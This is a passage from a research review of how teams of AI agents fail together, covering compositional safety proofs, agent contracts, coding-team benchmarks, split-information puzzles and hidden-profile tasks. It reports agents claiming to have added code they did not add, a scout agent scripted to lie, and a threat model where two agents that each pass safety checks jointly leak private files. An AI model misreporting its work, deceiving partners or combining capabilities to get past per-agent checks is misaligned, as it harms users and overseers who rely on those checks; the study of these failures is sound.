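Two agents can also cause harm together even when neither makes a mistake. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this for systems in which some capabilities depend on having several others at once. The proof needs only three capabilities. Suppose one agent can read private files and another can send data to outside addresses. Leaking a private file is forbidden and requires both capabilities. Neither agent can do this alone, so each passes a safety check, but together they can leak the file.

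In Spera's notation, the capabilities are u₁, u₂ and f, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. A set of capabilities is safe if applying all the rules to it never produces anything forbidden. If f is forbidden, {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe, but their union is not. This failure depends on the AND condition, which is that the rule needs both capabilities. If every rule needed only one, a team could reach only what some member could already reach alone.

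Such combinations occur in practice. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, 2026) modelled five protocols that agents use to communicate with tools and with each other, and found 30 failures that appeared only when they combined protocols. AND conditions are also common. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks of tool use had at least one step that depended on several capabilities at once. Most of these steps are presumably harmless, such as putting together an itinerary that requires both a flight and a hotel.

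Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine permissions. The theorem also proves less than the paper's claim that better component design cannot fix the problem. A stricter rule for single agents would fix it, since no team can leak private files if no agent may read them. But this rule would also exclude many useful and harmless teams.

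A less restrictive solution is to check the team's combined capabilities. Spera proves that a team is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include one of the smallest forbidden combinations. Finding all of these combinations can take a very long time, but a developer needs to do it only once for a given set of rules, and checking a new team against the list is then fast. A forbidden combination may need capabilities from three agents, so checking agents in pairs would not be enough.

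The theorem applies only partly to conversation. It assumes that someone has listed all the capabilities and the rules that connect them, and that agents pool everything they have. In a dialogue, an agent may never mention what it knows, so the check can raise false alarms.

More importantly, capabilities in this model never disappear, and adding an agent can only increase what a team can do. The model can therefore represent a team that achieves something forbidden, but not one that fails at a task one of its members could have done alone. If an agent's partners talk it out of the right answer, the answer still counts as available in the model.

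### Promises that depend on the partner

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to draw valid conclusions about a whole system from its parts. Each part promises a certain output, provided that its input meets stated conditions. In its simplest form, the rule is:

- If condition A holds, the first part guarantees condition B.
- If condition B holds, the second part guarantees condition C.
- Therefore, if condition A holds, the two parts together guarantee condition C.

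*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The agent assumes that a policy service provides valid authorisation, and it guarantees that refunds stay within the authorised limit. Suppose the policy service is also an agent, and it guarantees that the limit it reports for any valid order number complies with company rules. That limit satisfies the refund agent's assumption, so if both agents meet their guarantees, no refund for a valid order breaks the rules.

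The important step is to check that the first agent's promise covers everything the second assumes. If the policy agent reports limits in the currency of the order and the refund agent assumes US dollars, a developer can find the mismatch by comparing the two contracts, without running either agent. This works only if both contracts specify the currency. If they only require "an amount", the comparison won't reveal the mismatch.

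Bhardwaj and colleagues set similar conditions for combining two agents. The first agent's output must have the right type and, together with the handoff rules, must imply everything the second agent needs. The two agents' permissions must not conflict, and the output must still be suitable after the first agent recovers from an error.

These conditions cover a single handoff. In a dialogue, the promises can become circular. Suppose the policy agent allows a higher limit for damaged goods and relies on the refund agent to report damage, while the refund agent relies on the policy agent's messages to be accurate. The policy agent mentions the limit for damaged goods, and the refund agent takes this to mean that the goods are damaged. It reports the damage, and the policy agent approves the higher limit. Each relied on a false statement from the other, so each can claim its partner broke the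 agreement first.

The usual remedy is to order the promises in time. The first message must be correct without relying on the partner, and each later promise may rely only on earlier messages. If the first message is correct, and each later message is correct whenever all the earlier ones are, then the whole dialogue is correct. In the example, the refund agent would have to base any report of damage on the customer's own words.

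Agents also work as specified only some of the time. If the policy agent succeeds in 95% of runs, and the refund agent succeeds in 95% of the runs in which its assumption holds, both succeed in about 90% of runs. This calculation doesn't require the two agents' failures to be independent, but the refund agent's rate has to be measured on messages that the policy agent actually writes, because two messages can both meet the stated assumption even though one is much easier to misread.

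Assume-guarantee reasoning works best when both the conditions and the behaviour can be stated exactly. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents help write contracts for a program's functions, and a conventional solver checks them within set limits. The system found bugs in real device drivers. Program code has a precise meaning, so the solver can examine every case within those limits. No similar check is available for the agent itself, because its instructions are ordinary prose and its output varies from run to run.

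Current work on agents therefore mostly checks what they do during a run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* applies its contracts to the sequence of tool calls. A contract might require every request of a certain kind to eventually receive a response, so a request can still be waiting partway through a run without violating the contract. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checks individual messages between negotiating agents against fixed rules. It gives up a proof about all possible states so that the checks are fast enough for live use. Both methods can detect violations only in the runs they monitor.

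*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and verifying agents, found no general method for verifying an arbitrary group of agents from its parts. It lists contracts between agents as a research goal. It describes verifying communication protocols as a narrower and more tractable task, which includes proving that two agents can't end up waiting for each other forever.

Free language is hard to check because many of the conditions that matter have no exact test. A program can check that a message contains a number and a currency, but not reliably that it is clear, that it omits nothing important, or that the partner will understand "should be fine" as a guess. Another language model could judge these things, but its errors would add to the system's failure rate, just as a voting component's errors do.

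Developers can reduce the problem by putting the most important content in fixed fields instead of free text. The policy agent could send the order number, limit and currency in these fields and use prose only for its explanation. A program could then block any refund above the limit, even if the explanation misled the refund agent. But a refund within the limit could still go to a customer who was not entitled to it.

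## Controlled experiments that divide the work between agents

Proofs can show that sound agents may fail as a team, but not how often real ones do. One way to measure this is to give a job to a single agent, split the same job between two or more agents, and compare the team's score with the single agent's, called the solo baseline. If a team using the same model scores lower, the cause must lie in how the agents divided, shared or combined the work, since the model's general ability is the same in both cases.

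Programming suits this design because a test suite can grade the finished code regardless of what the agents said to each other, so most of the evidence is about code.

### How CooperBench works

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Stanford University and SAP, contains 652 tasks. Each task is to add two features to an open-source software library. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. The researchers wrote tests and a reference solution for every feature. They also wrote combined solutions that pass all the tests, which proves that the features are compatible. But the features overlap, and in 77% of tasks the two reference solutions conflict.

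Each agent receives one feature and sees only that feature's description. It works on its own copy of the code and can't see its partner's edits. The agents can message each other at any time, and each message appears in the recipient's next prompt. When both agents finish, a program merges their changes. If ordinary merging doesn't produce working code, the program tries keeping both agents' lines, and then uses a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts such as differences in formatting. It then runs both test suites on the merged code, and the pair succeeds only if both pass.

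In the solo baseline, one agent builds both features. Each agent can take up to 100 actions, so a pair can take twice as many as a single agent.

### Pairs against single agents

The first version of the paper, from January 2026, reports results for five models:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
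| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

Pairs using the two strongest models succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks, while one agent doing all the work succeeded on almost half. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Coding skill did not prevent this gap. MiniMax-M2 was a much better programmer than Qwen3-Coder when working alone, but the two scored almost the same in pairs.

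The message channel made almost no difference to the success rate. Pairs succeeded on 17.1% of tasks on average with it and 17.6% without it, even though the agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. The messages did help them avoid conflicting edits. With GPT-5, pairs succeeded using ordinary merging alone on 20% of tasks with messages and 14% without. But this advantage disappeared once the merging program tried keeping both agents' lines.

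One transcript suggests why so much discussion achieved so little. Two agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups. The first was to add a setting for whether "CA" and "ca" belong in the same group, and the second a setting to reverse the order. Both settings belonged in the same part of the code, so the agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which lines. The second agent added both settings to its version and reported that the first agent's setting was "True" by default. The correct default was "False", but neither agent noticed the error. Like the date format in the hotel example, the default was a convention that the agents needed to share but didn't check.

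To look for causes more systematically, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three groups:

- **Expectation (42%):** One agent explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it were not.
- **Commitment (32%):** An agent did not do what it had promised. In one run, an agent reported that it had added a check at the start of a function, but the merged code did not contain the check.
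- **Communication (26%):** The agents did not exchange something they needed to know. One asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and never got an answer.

With 50 runs, the margin of error on each share is more than 10 percentage points, so the order of the three causes is uncertain. Assigning failures to these categories also requires judgement. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a run in which one agent warned its partner that copying a piece of its code would create a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that piece. The partner had clearly received the warning, but a reader could attribute the failure to a wrong expectation or to poor communication.

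A small trial tested larger teams on 46 tasks. The success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop may reflect a larger workload. If each additional agent brought another feature, and features failed independently, the rate would fall to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, even if the agents did not interfere with each other. The measured decline was steeper, but the tasks were not typical, since pairs did far better on them than on the whole benchmark.

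### When each agent can do its own part

A pair can fail because one agent cannot build its feature or because the two agents' work does not fit together. Only the second is an emergent failure, and the solo baseline does not separate the two.

In the version of their paper presented at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues looked at tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone. Pairs using the best models still failed about half the time.

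A hypothetical example shows how this conditional failure rate differs from the ordinary comparison. Suppose a single agent building both features succeeds on 50 of 100 tasks, and a pair succeeds on 30. The pair is 20 percentage points below the solo baseline and fails on 70% of all tasks. On 40 of the tasks, at least one agent can't build its feature even without a partner, so the pair fails whatever the agents tell each other. On the other 60, each agent can build its feature, but the pair still fails on 30, so its conditional failure rate is 50%.

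The solo baseline is useful for deciding whether to use one agent or two, but a single agent has to make twice as many changes as each agent in a pair, although it can plan them together. If the single agent often lost track of one feature while working on the other, a pair could beat it and still fail many runs because of poor coordination. The conditional rate compares the joint result with what each agent achieved on its own part, which is much closer to comparing per-agent unit tests with a whole-system test.

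Some of the failures could still be due to chance, since an agent that built its feature once might fail on another run. If each agent succeeded in only 71% of runs, and their failures were independent, about half of the pairs would fail even with perfect coordination. If each succeeded in 90% of runs, only 19% of the pairs would fail by chance.

A more direct method is to test the same code twice, first separately and then after merging. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this with ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 tasks in which two developers independently send requests to their own agents.

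In the "contradictory" tasks, both requests require changes to the same code. For example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and the other wants the option of descending order. Each agent may rewrite the same line differently, even though one line could do both. In the "complementary" tasks, the agents write parts that have to fit together. One agent's function might return a list when the other agent's code expects a dictionary.

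Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked at the same time on contradictory tasks. In 58% of their failures, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of merging the two passed the joint tests. Chance variation between runs can't explain these cases, because the same code passed separately and failed together.

Giving the agents their unit tests did not solve the problem. When each agent could run the tests for its own request and fix its code, pairs succeeded on 38% of contradictory tasks, compared with 98% for a single agent that had both requests and all the tests.

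Both benchmarks test how agents handle a conflict once there is one, so their results don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary projects. Mediratta and colleagues discarded any contradictory task in which merging two correct solutions would have worked, and the features in CooperBench overlap by design.

### Newer models and larger teams

In later results on the CooperBench website, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents that could only exchange messages, as in the original experiment, succeeded on 13 of 50 tasks. A single agent succeeded on 24, so the gap was about as large as it was for GPT-5.

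The gap became much smaller when the agents could also fetch each other's code through Git, a system for tracking and merging versions of files. On the full benchmark, CooperBench (2026) reports success rates of 51% for pairs with shared Git and 56% for a single agent. The rate was 61% for teams with a shared task list, a shared scratchpad and a lead agent that combined both agents' work and reran the tests. These teams took a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds per task, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for a single agent.

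Differences of about five points are close to the margin of error, even with about 650 tasks per arrangement. Smaller tests are less reliable. In one test of 50 tasks, pairs with shared Git completed 28 and a single agent completed 24, but in another the pairs completed 25 and the single agent 27. The harness, which is the software around the model, also affects the results. With a different harness, CooperBench reports 42% for pairs with shared Git and 56% for a single agent.

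Letting agents see each other's code also created a new way to fail. In 32% of the pairs with shared Git, both agents submitted identical code. The report describes the agents as copying from each other until only one of the two features was left. Most failures in both team arrangements involved merged code so broken that no tests could run.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes trials with much larger teams. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all the agents shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tried five Claude models and three prompts. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified the types of team, and the third named one agent as chief executive.

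The agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that become part of the project only when someone merges them. In groups of 80 agents, the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. The agents' changes often conflicted and were then abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because their agents rarely worked on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate when its agents often worked on the same files.

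Keeping to separate files can be sensible, and some successful pairs in CooperBench also divided up files or lines. But this works only when the job has separable parts, so an agent that has learned to avoid conflicts this way could still fail when two requests concern the same line.

The merge rate is also a poor measure of the result's quality. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces, and the choice of prompt made little difference. Anthropic did not report a solo baseline for the game, so the trials don't show whether one agent would have done better.

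In another trial, agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, a job in which one agent's mistake does not undermine another's work. A group of 45 agents using Mythos Preview and a shared forum found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working independently. But the group processed four times as much text and could search anywhere, while the independent agents were limited to assigned parts of the code. Within those parts, the two methods used roughly the same amount of text per flaw.

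### Comparing team arrangements

To compare single agents with teams fairly, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT gave both the same tools, task prompts and total computing budget in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. The five arrangements were a single agent, independent agents whose answers a program combined without checking, agents under an orchestrator, peers that debated, and a mix of the last two.

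The effect of using a team depended mostly on the task. In this table, the changes are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as +81%:

| Task | Average score of a single agent | Change with a team, depending on the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
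| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The average change across all the benchmarks was −0.3%, because these large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Financial analysis divides naturally, since one agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the previous one. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, then spent much of its budget on messages.

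Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide. Single agents averaged 34% on a benchmark of computer administration tasks, yet adding an orchestrator lowered the score by 19%. On office work, where single agents averaged 63%, debating peers raised the score by 6%. Two of the six benchmarks, including the one for fixing software, used only 20 tasks per combination. Because the budgets were equal, each agent in a team could do less work than an agent working alone, so the study does not rule out gains from a team with more computing power.

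TeamBench assigns planning, carrying out and checking a task to separate agents. Its leaderboard also shows the largest gain for a model that does poorly alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12% alone and 29% as a team. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 36% to 38%, and GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 33% to 29%.

Appointing a leader may achieve little unless the leader has a specific job. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) analyses 1,902 runs of coding teams. In repeat tests with eight agents and conflicting work, teams with a coordinator did no better than teams without one. This matches Anthropic's experience with the chief executive prompt. In the later CooperBench tests, the lead agent had to combine the code, but it also had shared tools. These teams succeeded on 31 of 50 tasks with all their tools, but only 15 of 46 without the scratchpad.

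Many comparisons of this kind rely on one run per task. *When Agents Coordinate* found that some measures of coordination barely changed between sessions, while others varied considerably even with the same model and task.

### Whether dividing work always has a cost

The gains in financial analysis show that dividing work can help. But when the parts are closely connected, some loss might be unavoidable for any workers who can't see what the others are doing. In that case, the results would be weak evidence about AI agents in particular.

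*The Specification Gap* (2026) partly supports this view. Two agents that each wrote part of a program succeeded 25 to 39 percentage points less often than a single agent. The gap remained even when the instructions named the data structures to use. The paper attributes it to the difficulty of writing compatible code without shared state, which would affect people too.

Khatua and colleagues therefore tested pairs of human developers under the same constraints. The pairs solved about 9 in 10 tasks, compared with 3 in 10 for agents. The abstract doesn't give the number of pairs or tasks, so we can't tell how precise the human figure is. With only ten tasks, nine successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 55% to almost 100%.

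The comparison doesn't isolate teamwork either, because the developers may also have been better at building the features. But if human pairs fail on only a tenth of the tasks, whatever the reason, dividing the work can't make failure unavoidable on more than a tenth. The abstract's conclusion that the overhead of splitting work is not the root cause of the agents' failures is therefore reasonable if the human sample was large enough.

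ParallACT provides evidence that doesn't depend on a comparison with people. Mediratta and colleagues gave the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 agents in several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents at the same time, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at the same time, with the most successful message system | 32% | 77% |
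| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at the same time, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |

When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, pairs did nearly as well as the solo baseline and cost about the same as pairs working in parallel. These results cover only 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks, but tests with open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) gave similar results. Across six combinations of model and harness, working in sequence matched the solo baseline of 60% on contradictory tasks and came within one percentage point of it on complementary ones. Most of the drop from the solo baseline therefore came from agents working at the same time without seeing each other's changes.

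When the agents took turns, the second sometimes overwrote the first one's work, and a queue of a hundred agents would be very slow. Agents could in principle coordinate by message instead, and their messages were mostly about the right piece of code. But recipients read less than a quarter of the messages before making their first edit, and left about a third unread. Some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed, for example because each agent left the merging to the other.

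As the last row of the table suggests, these experiments are also hard to interpret because dividing the work in CooperBench and ParallACT divides the information too. Each agent normally sees only its own request. When both agents knew both requests, the gap to the solo baseline nearly closed, which suggests that missing information caused much of it. But the agents also divided the work differently when they knew both requests. In 85% of their conversations about contradictory tasks, they put one agent in charge of the disputed code, and in 15% one agent did the whole job while the other withdrew.

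## Controlled experiments that divide the information between agents

Other experiments divide the information between agents but not the work. Researchers take a problem that one agent solves easily, split the facts between two agents so that neither can solve it alone, and ask them for a joint answer. If both agents run the same model and score lower together than that model does alone with all the facts, the loss should come from the conversation rather than the reasoning.

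This holds only if one agent can also solve the problem when given both partial descriptions. Combining them may be hard even without a partner, so a good experiment also measures how well one agent does it alone.

### Mazes with half the map hidden

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 language models on 6-by-6 mazes drawn with text symbols. Two agents each received a copy of the same maze with about half the cells replaced by question marks. Together, the two copies showed every cell. The agents could write whatever they liked, but they had to agree on each move before making it, and stepping into a wall ended the game. A dialogue could last up to 50 turns.

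Another language model read the transcript and extracted the agreed route. A program then scored the route under many coordinate systems and kept the highest score, so no pair lost points for using an unusual notation that the program could recognise. The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest path from start to goal and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. If the shortest path has eight steps and the pair gets stuck two steps from the goal, it scores 0.75.

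Each model also played alone, once with the complete map and once with both half-maps, for 100 games per model in each setting. Half the models were nearly perfect with the complete map, and about a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. Almost all did worse again when each half-map went to a different copy of the model. The pair had the same information as the single agent, so this last drop came from having to share it through conversation.

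Some models did much worse in pairs than alone. GPT-4.1 mini could solve these mazes alone, but pairs of it scored 0.39 on average and reached the goal in only 1% of games. Pairs of o3, a stronger model, scored 0.88 and reached it in 66%. In one game, o3 opened by naming its coordinate system, listing every cell on its map and asking about the missing ones. GPT-4.1 mini opened by mentioning only the cells next to the start and asking what its partner saw there.

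Most dialogues ended within 20 to 40 short messages, so their length doesn't explain the losses. Some losses came from the test itself. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes split up to explore the maze separately, which the instructions didn't forbid but the grading program counted as a failure. The instructions also told agents to hurry because the game was timed, which may have discouraged them from comparing maps carefully.

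### A mix-up over coordinates

In a game between two Grok 3 agents, the cell to the right of the start was open and the cell below it was a wall. Agent A could see only the cell on the right, and Agent B only the one below. Agent A wrote the row first in its coordinates, without saying so, while Agent B wrote the column first.

| Cell | Contents | Agent A's name for it | Agent B's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
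| Right of the start | Open, visible only to Agent A | (1,2) | (2,1) |
| Below the start | Wall, visible only to Agent B | (2,1) | (1,2) |

Agent A proposed moving right to (1,2). Agent B replied that its map had a wall there and suggested moving down to (2,1), which Agent A had listed as open. Agent A noted that its own map showed a path at (1,2), but it accepted Agent B's claim and agreed to move down. The cell they chose was actually a wall, and (1,2) was open.

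The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) read the same in both coordinate systems, just as "04/04" does in the hotel example. But the disagreement about (1,2) was a clear warning, because two copies of one maze can't show a path and a wall in the same cell. Either an agent had misread its map or the agents meant different cells. Agent A deferred to its partner instead of finding out which.

This failure was only partly emergent, because Agent A had listed (2,1) as open when its map showed a question mark there, an error that a per-agent unit test could have caught.

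### Where the conversation breaks down

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended this design from mazes to 32 kinds of puzzle. They define the tax as the average score of one agent with the complete problem minus the average score of two copies with half the facts each:

tax = S(solo) − S(pair)

For this difference to measure coordination, the tasks have to meet four conditions:

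- One agent with all the facts usually succeeds. Otherwise, a pair may fail because the problem is too hard.
- Neither half of the facts is enough. Otherwise, one agent could ignore its partner.
- A program can calculate the right answer and score the agents' answer from 0 to 1.
- The same facts can be described in several ways, for example by counting rows from the top or the bottom. Otherwise, the agents could paste their halves together without agreeing on what anything means.

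Eleven of the tasks were spatial, such as finding a route through one-way streets. Another eleven were about relationships, such as those in a family tree, and ten required satisfying constraints, such as scheduling meetings across time zones. Sun and colleagues tested 11 models, with 50 runs per task and setting. They also gave one agent both halves, as in the maze study.

| Tasks | One agent, complete problem | One agent, both halves | Two agents, one half each |
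|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Relationships | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Constraints | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

On spatial tasks, the tax was 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. About 0.05 of this appeared when one agent had to combine both halves, so the remaining 0.27 came from the conversation. Across the three groups of tasks, conversation accounted for 80% to 86% of the tax. The limit of 50 exchanges had little effect, since leaving out the dialogues that reached it reduced the average loss only from 28.1% to 27.4% of the solo score.

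To see what went wrong, the researchers had a language model check each dialogue for four behaviours:

- **Grounding:** Every claim comes from something that one of the agents was given. In one failed run, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent drew a combined map but swapped the rows and columns of its own walls, which put walls in places where neither agent had seen any.
- **Querying:** At least one agent asks for a specific fact. Two GPT-4o mini agents took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle and never asked for one. They got 1 of 12 entries right.
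- **Integration:** An agent writes out the combined facts before proposing an answer. Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents in a maze agreed on a single move and ended the game after four messages.
- **Re-derivation:** The partner works through the answer before accepting it. Another DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent proposed a route through a cell that its own combined map showed as a wall, and ended the game in the same message.

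Two-thirds of the failed dialogues lacked at least two of these behaviours, and 13% had all four. But these figures don't establish that the missing behaviours caused the failures, since weaker models might skip these behaviours and also fail because of other mistakes.

A change to the instructions provides better evidence. The new instructions required agents to cite a source for each claim, ask a specific question in their second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recalculate a partner's answer before ending. This recovered about 38% of the tax, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 52%. The dialogues took slightly fewer turns but contained about 43% more text. The gain in points is less clear because the paper reports an average rise of 0.079 in its main results but 0.037 in its comparison of dialogue lengths.

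### Pairs of different models

Both studies also paired strong models with weak ones. The strong agent in a maze can veto any bad move, so one might expect it to protect the pair from a weak partner's mistakes. It did so only partly:

| Stronger and weaker model | Tasks | Two of the stronger | Two of the weaker | Mixed, stronger first | Mixed, weaker first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | Mazes | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
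| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | Mazes | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano | All 32 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 nano | All 32 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4.1 nano | All 32 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

All the mixed pairs scored closer to two copies of the stronger model than to two copies of the weaker one, except that GPT-4.1 mini and o3 scored about halfway between the two when GPT-4.1 mini opened the maze dialogue. The studies found different effects of speaking order. In the mazes, pairs usually did better when the stronger model spoke first. Davidson and colleagues suggest that agents imitate the opening message. When GPT-4.1 mini began with a vague proposal to move right, o3 no longer listed its whole map and planned only the next moves. Trials that swap the model partway through a dialogue test this idea more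 directly. On the 32 tasks, however, pairs did not consistently do better when the stronger model spoke first, and the pair with GPT-5 did slightly better when the weaker model began. With only three such combinations, the effect could depend on the task or on the models.

Some mixed pairs scored lower than either model did with a copy of itself, and others scored higher. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.39 and 0.36 with copies of themselves, but 0.28 or 0.32 together, depending on which opened the dialogue. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with a copy of itself and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.76, but together they scored 0.86 when Gemini opened the dialogue. A developer who tests an agent only with a copy of itself could be badly wrong about how well it will work with another company's agent.

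### Facts that nobody knows are missing

The question marks in a maze show each agent exactly what it needs to ask, whereas neither agent in the hotel example had any sign that something was missing. Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study a similar problem in human groups. *Consilience* (2026) traces these tasks to work by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985. Every member receives some shared facts that favour a wrong option. Each member also holds a different one of the facts that reveal the right option, but nobody knows that the others have different information.

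*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of four agents choosing where to evacuate. They all know that a bridge leads to a city with well-stocked hotels, that a tunnel leads to a town with shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill, so the hill seems the worst choice. But one agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire has stopped the truck. None of these four facts is alarming enough alone to change the decision, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the group should drive up the hill.

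People find such tasks hard too. *Consilience* cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups spent much more time discussing facts everyone knew than facts only one member knew, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. When Li and colleagues tested people on three tasks, 12.5% chose correctly before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% of people who had all the facts from the start. For GPT-4.1 agents, the corresponding figures were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%.

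On the full 65-task benchmark, HiddenBench, groups of agents averaged 30.1% across 15 models, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

Anthropic ran a similar test with Claude models in August 2026. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. Each model took part in 400 episodes. In groups using Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes. For the other models, the figure was 17% to 36%, even though single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. A group that decided by a single coin toss would be right half the time, so for these models the discussion usually led to the option that the misleading shared facts favored.

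The groups could fail because agents don't mention their private facts, or because their partners hear those facts but don't change their minds. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so these agents could use the facts once they had them. Merely telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was much less effective, with 46.7% accuracy on the three original tasks.

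Complete disclosure is not always practical, so the researchers also tried a short procedure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks rose to 80%, even though no one told the agents that their information differed.

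### Partners that lie

An agent that readily accepts new facts from a partner is also easier to deceive. Anthropic tested this with a single listening agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The scouts followed scripts, so this experiment is closer to a unit test of one agent than to a dialogue.

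Making agents more sceptical would help them resist the liar but could worsen the hidden-profile failure. When three agents favour one option and a fourth reports a fact against it, that fact may be decisive in a hidden-profile task but a lie in the scout test. An agent that always discounts a lone report will resist the liar but ignore the decisive fact, while an agent that always believes one will accept both the fact and the lie. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust can solve both problems.

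An agent can do better by considering why no other report supports a claim. A lie about a road that two other scouts have seen contradicts their reports. In a hidden-profile task, the decisive fact contradicts nothing, but nobody else has the information to confirm it. An agent could reject claims that conflict with several independent reports and investigate those that are merely unconfirmed, although a liar who invents facts that nobody can check would defeat this rule. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, which suggests that an agent can be good at both.

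Adding dissent has similarly mixed effects. Li and colleagues instructed one of four agents to argue against the others on three tasks. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. The Gemini groups already usually found the right answer, so the dissenter mostly disrupted them.

### Failing to share and failing to combine

The forced-disclosure results suggest that agents mainly fail to share what they know, but *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of larger teams, reaches a different conclusion. It divided the data for 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number held by any agent or sorting all the numbers, among 2 to 100 agents. The agents communicated by direct message, broadcast or shared files. With three models and six team sizes, there were 1,620 experiments in total. A run counted as a full success only if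 every agent submitted the right answer.

The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 37%. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but can't combine what they learn, but their evidence only partly supports this. They classified roughly 300 runs, half of which were successful. In 29% of these runs, agents received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer. The most common problem, in 37% of runs, was a failure to gather information, because agents answered before hearing from enough partners. For example, one agent in a team of 100 submitted its answer after contacting only 28 others.

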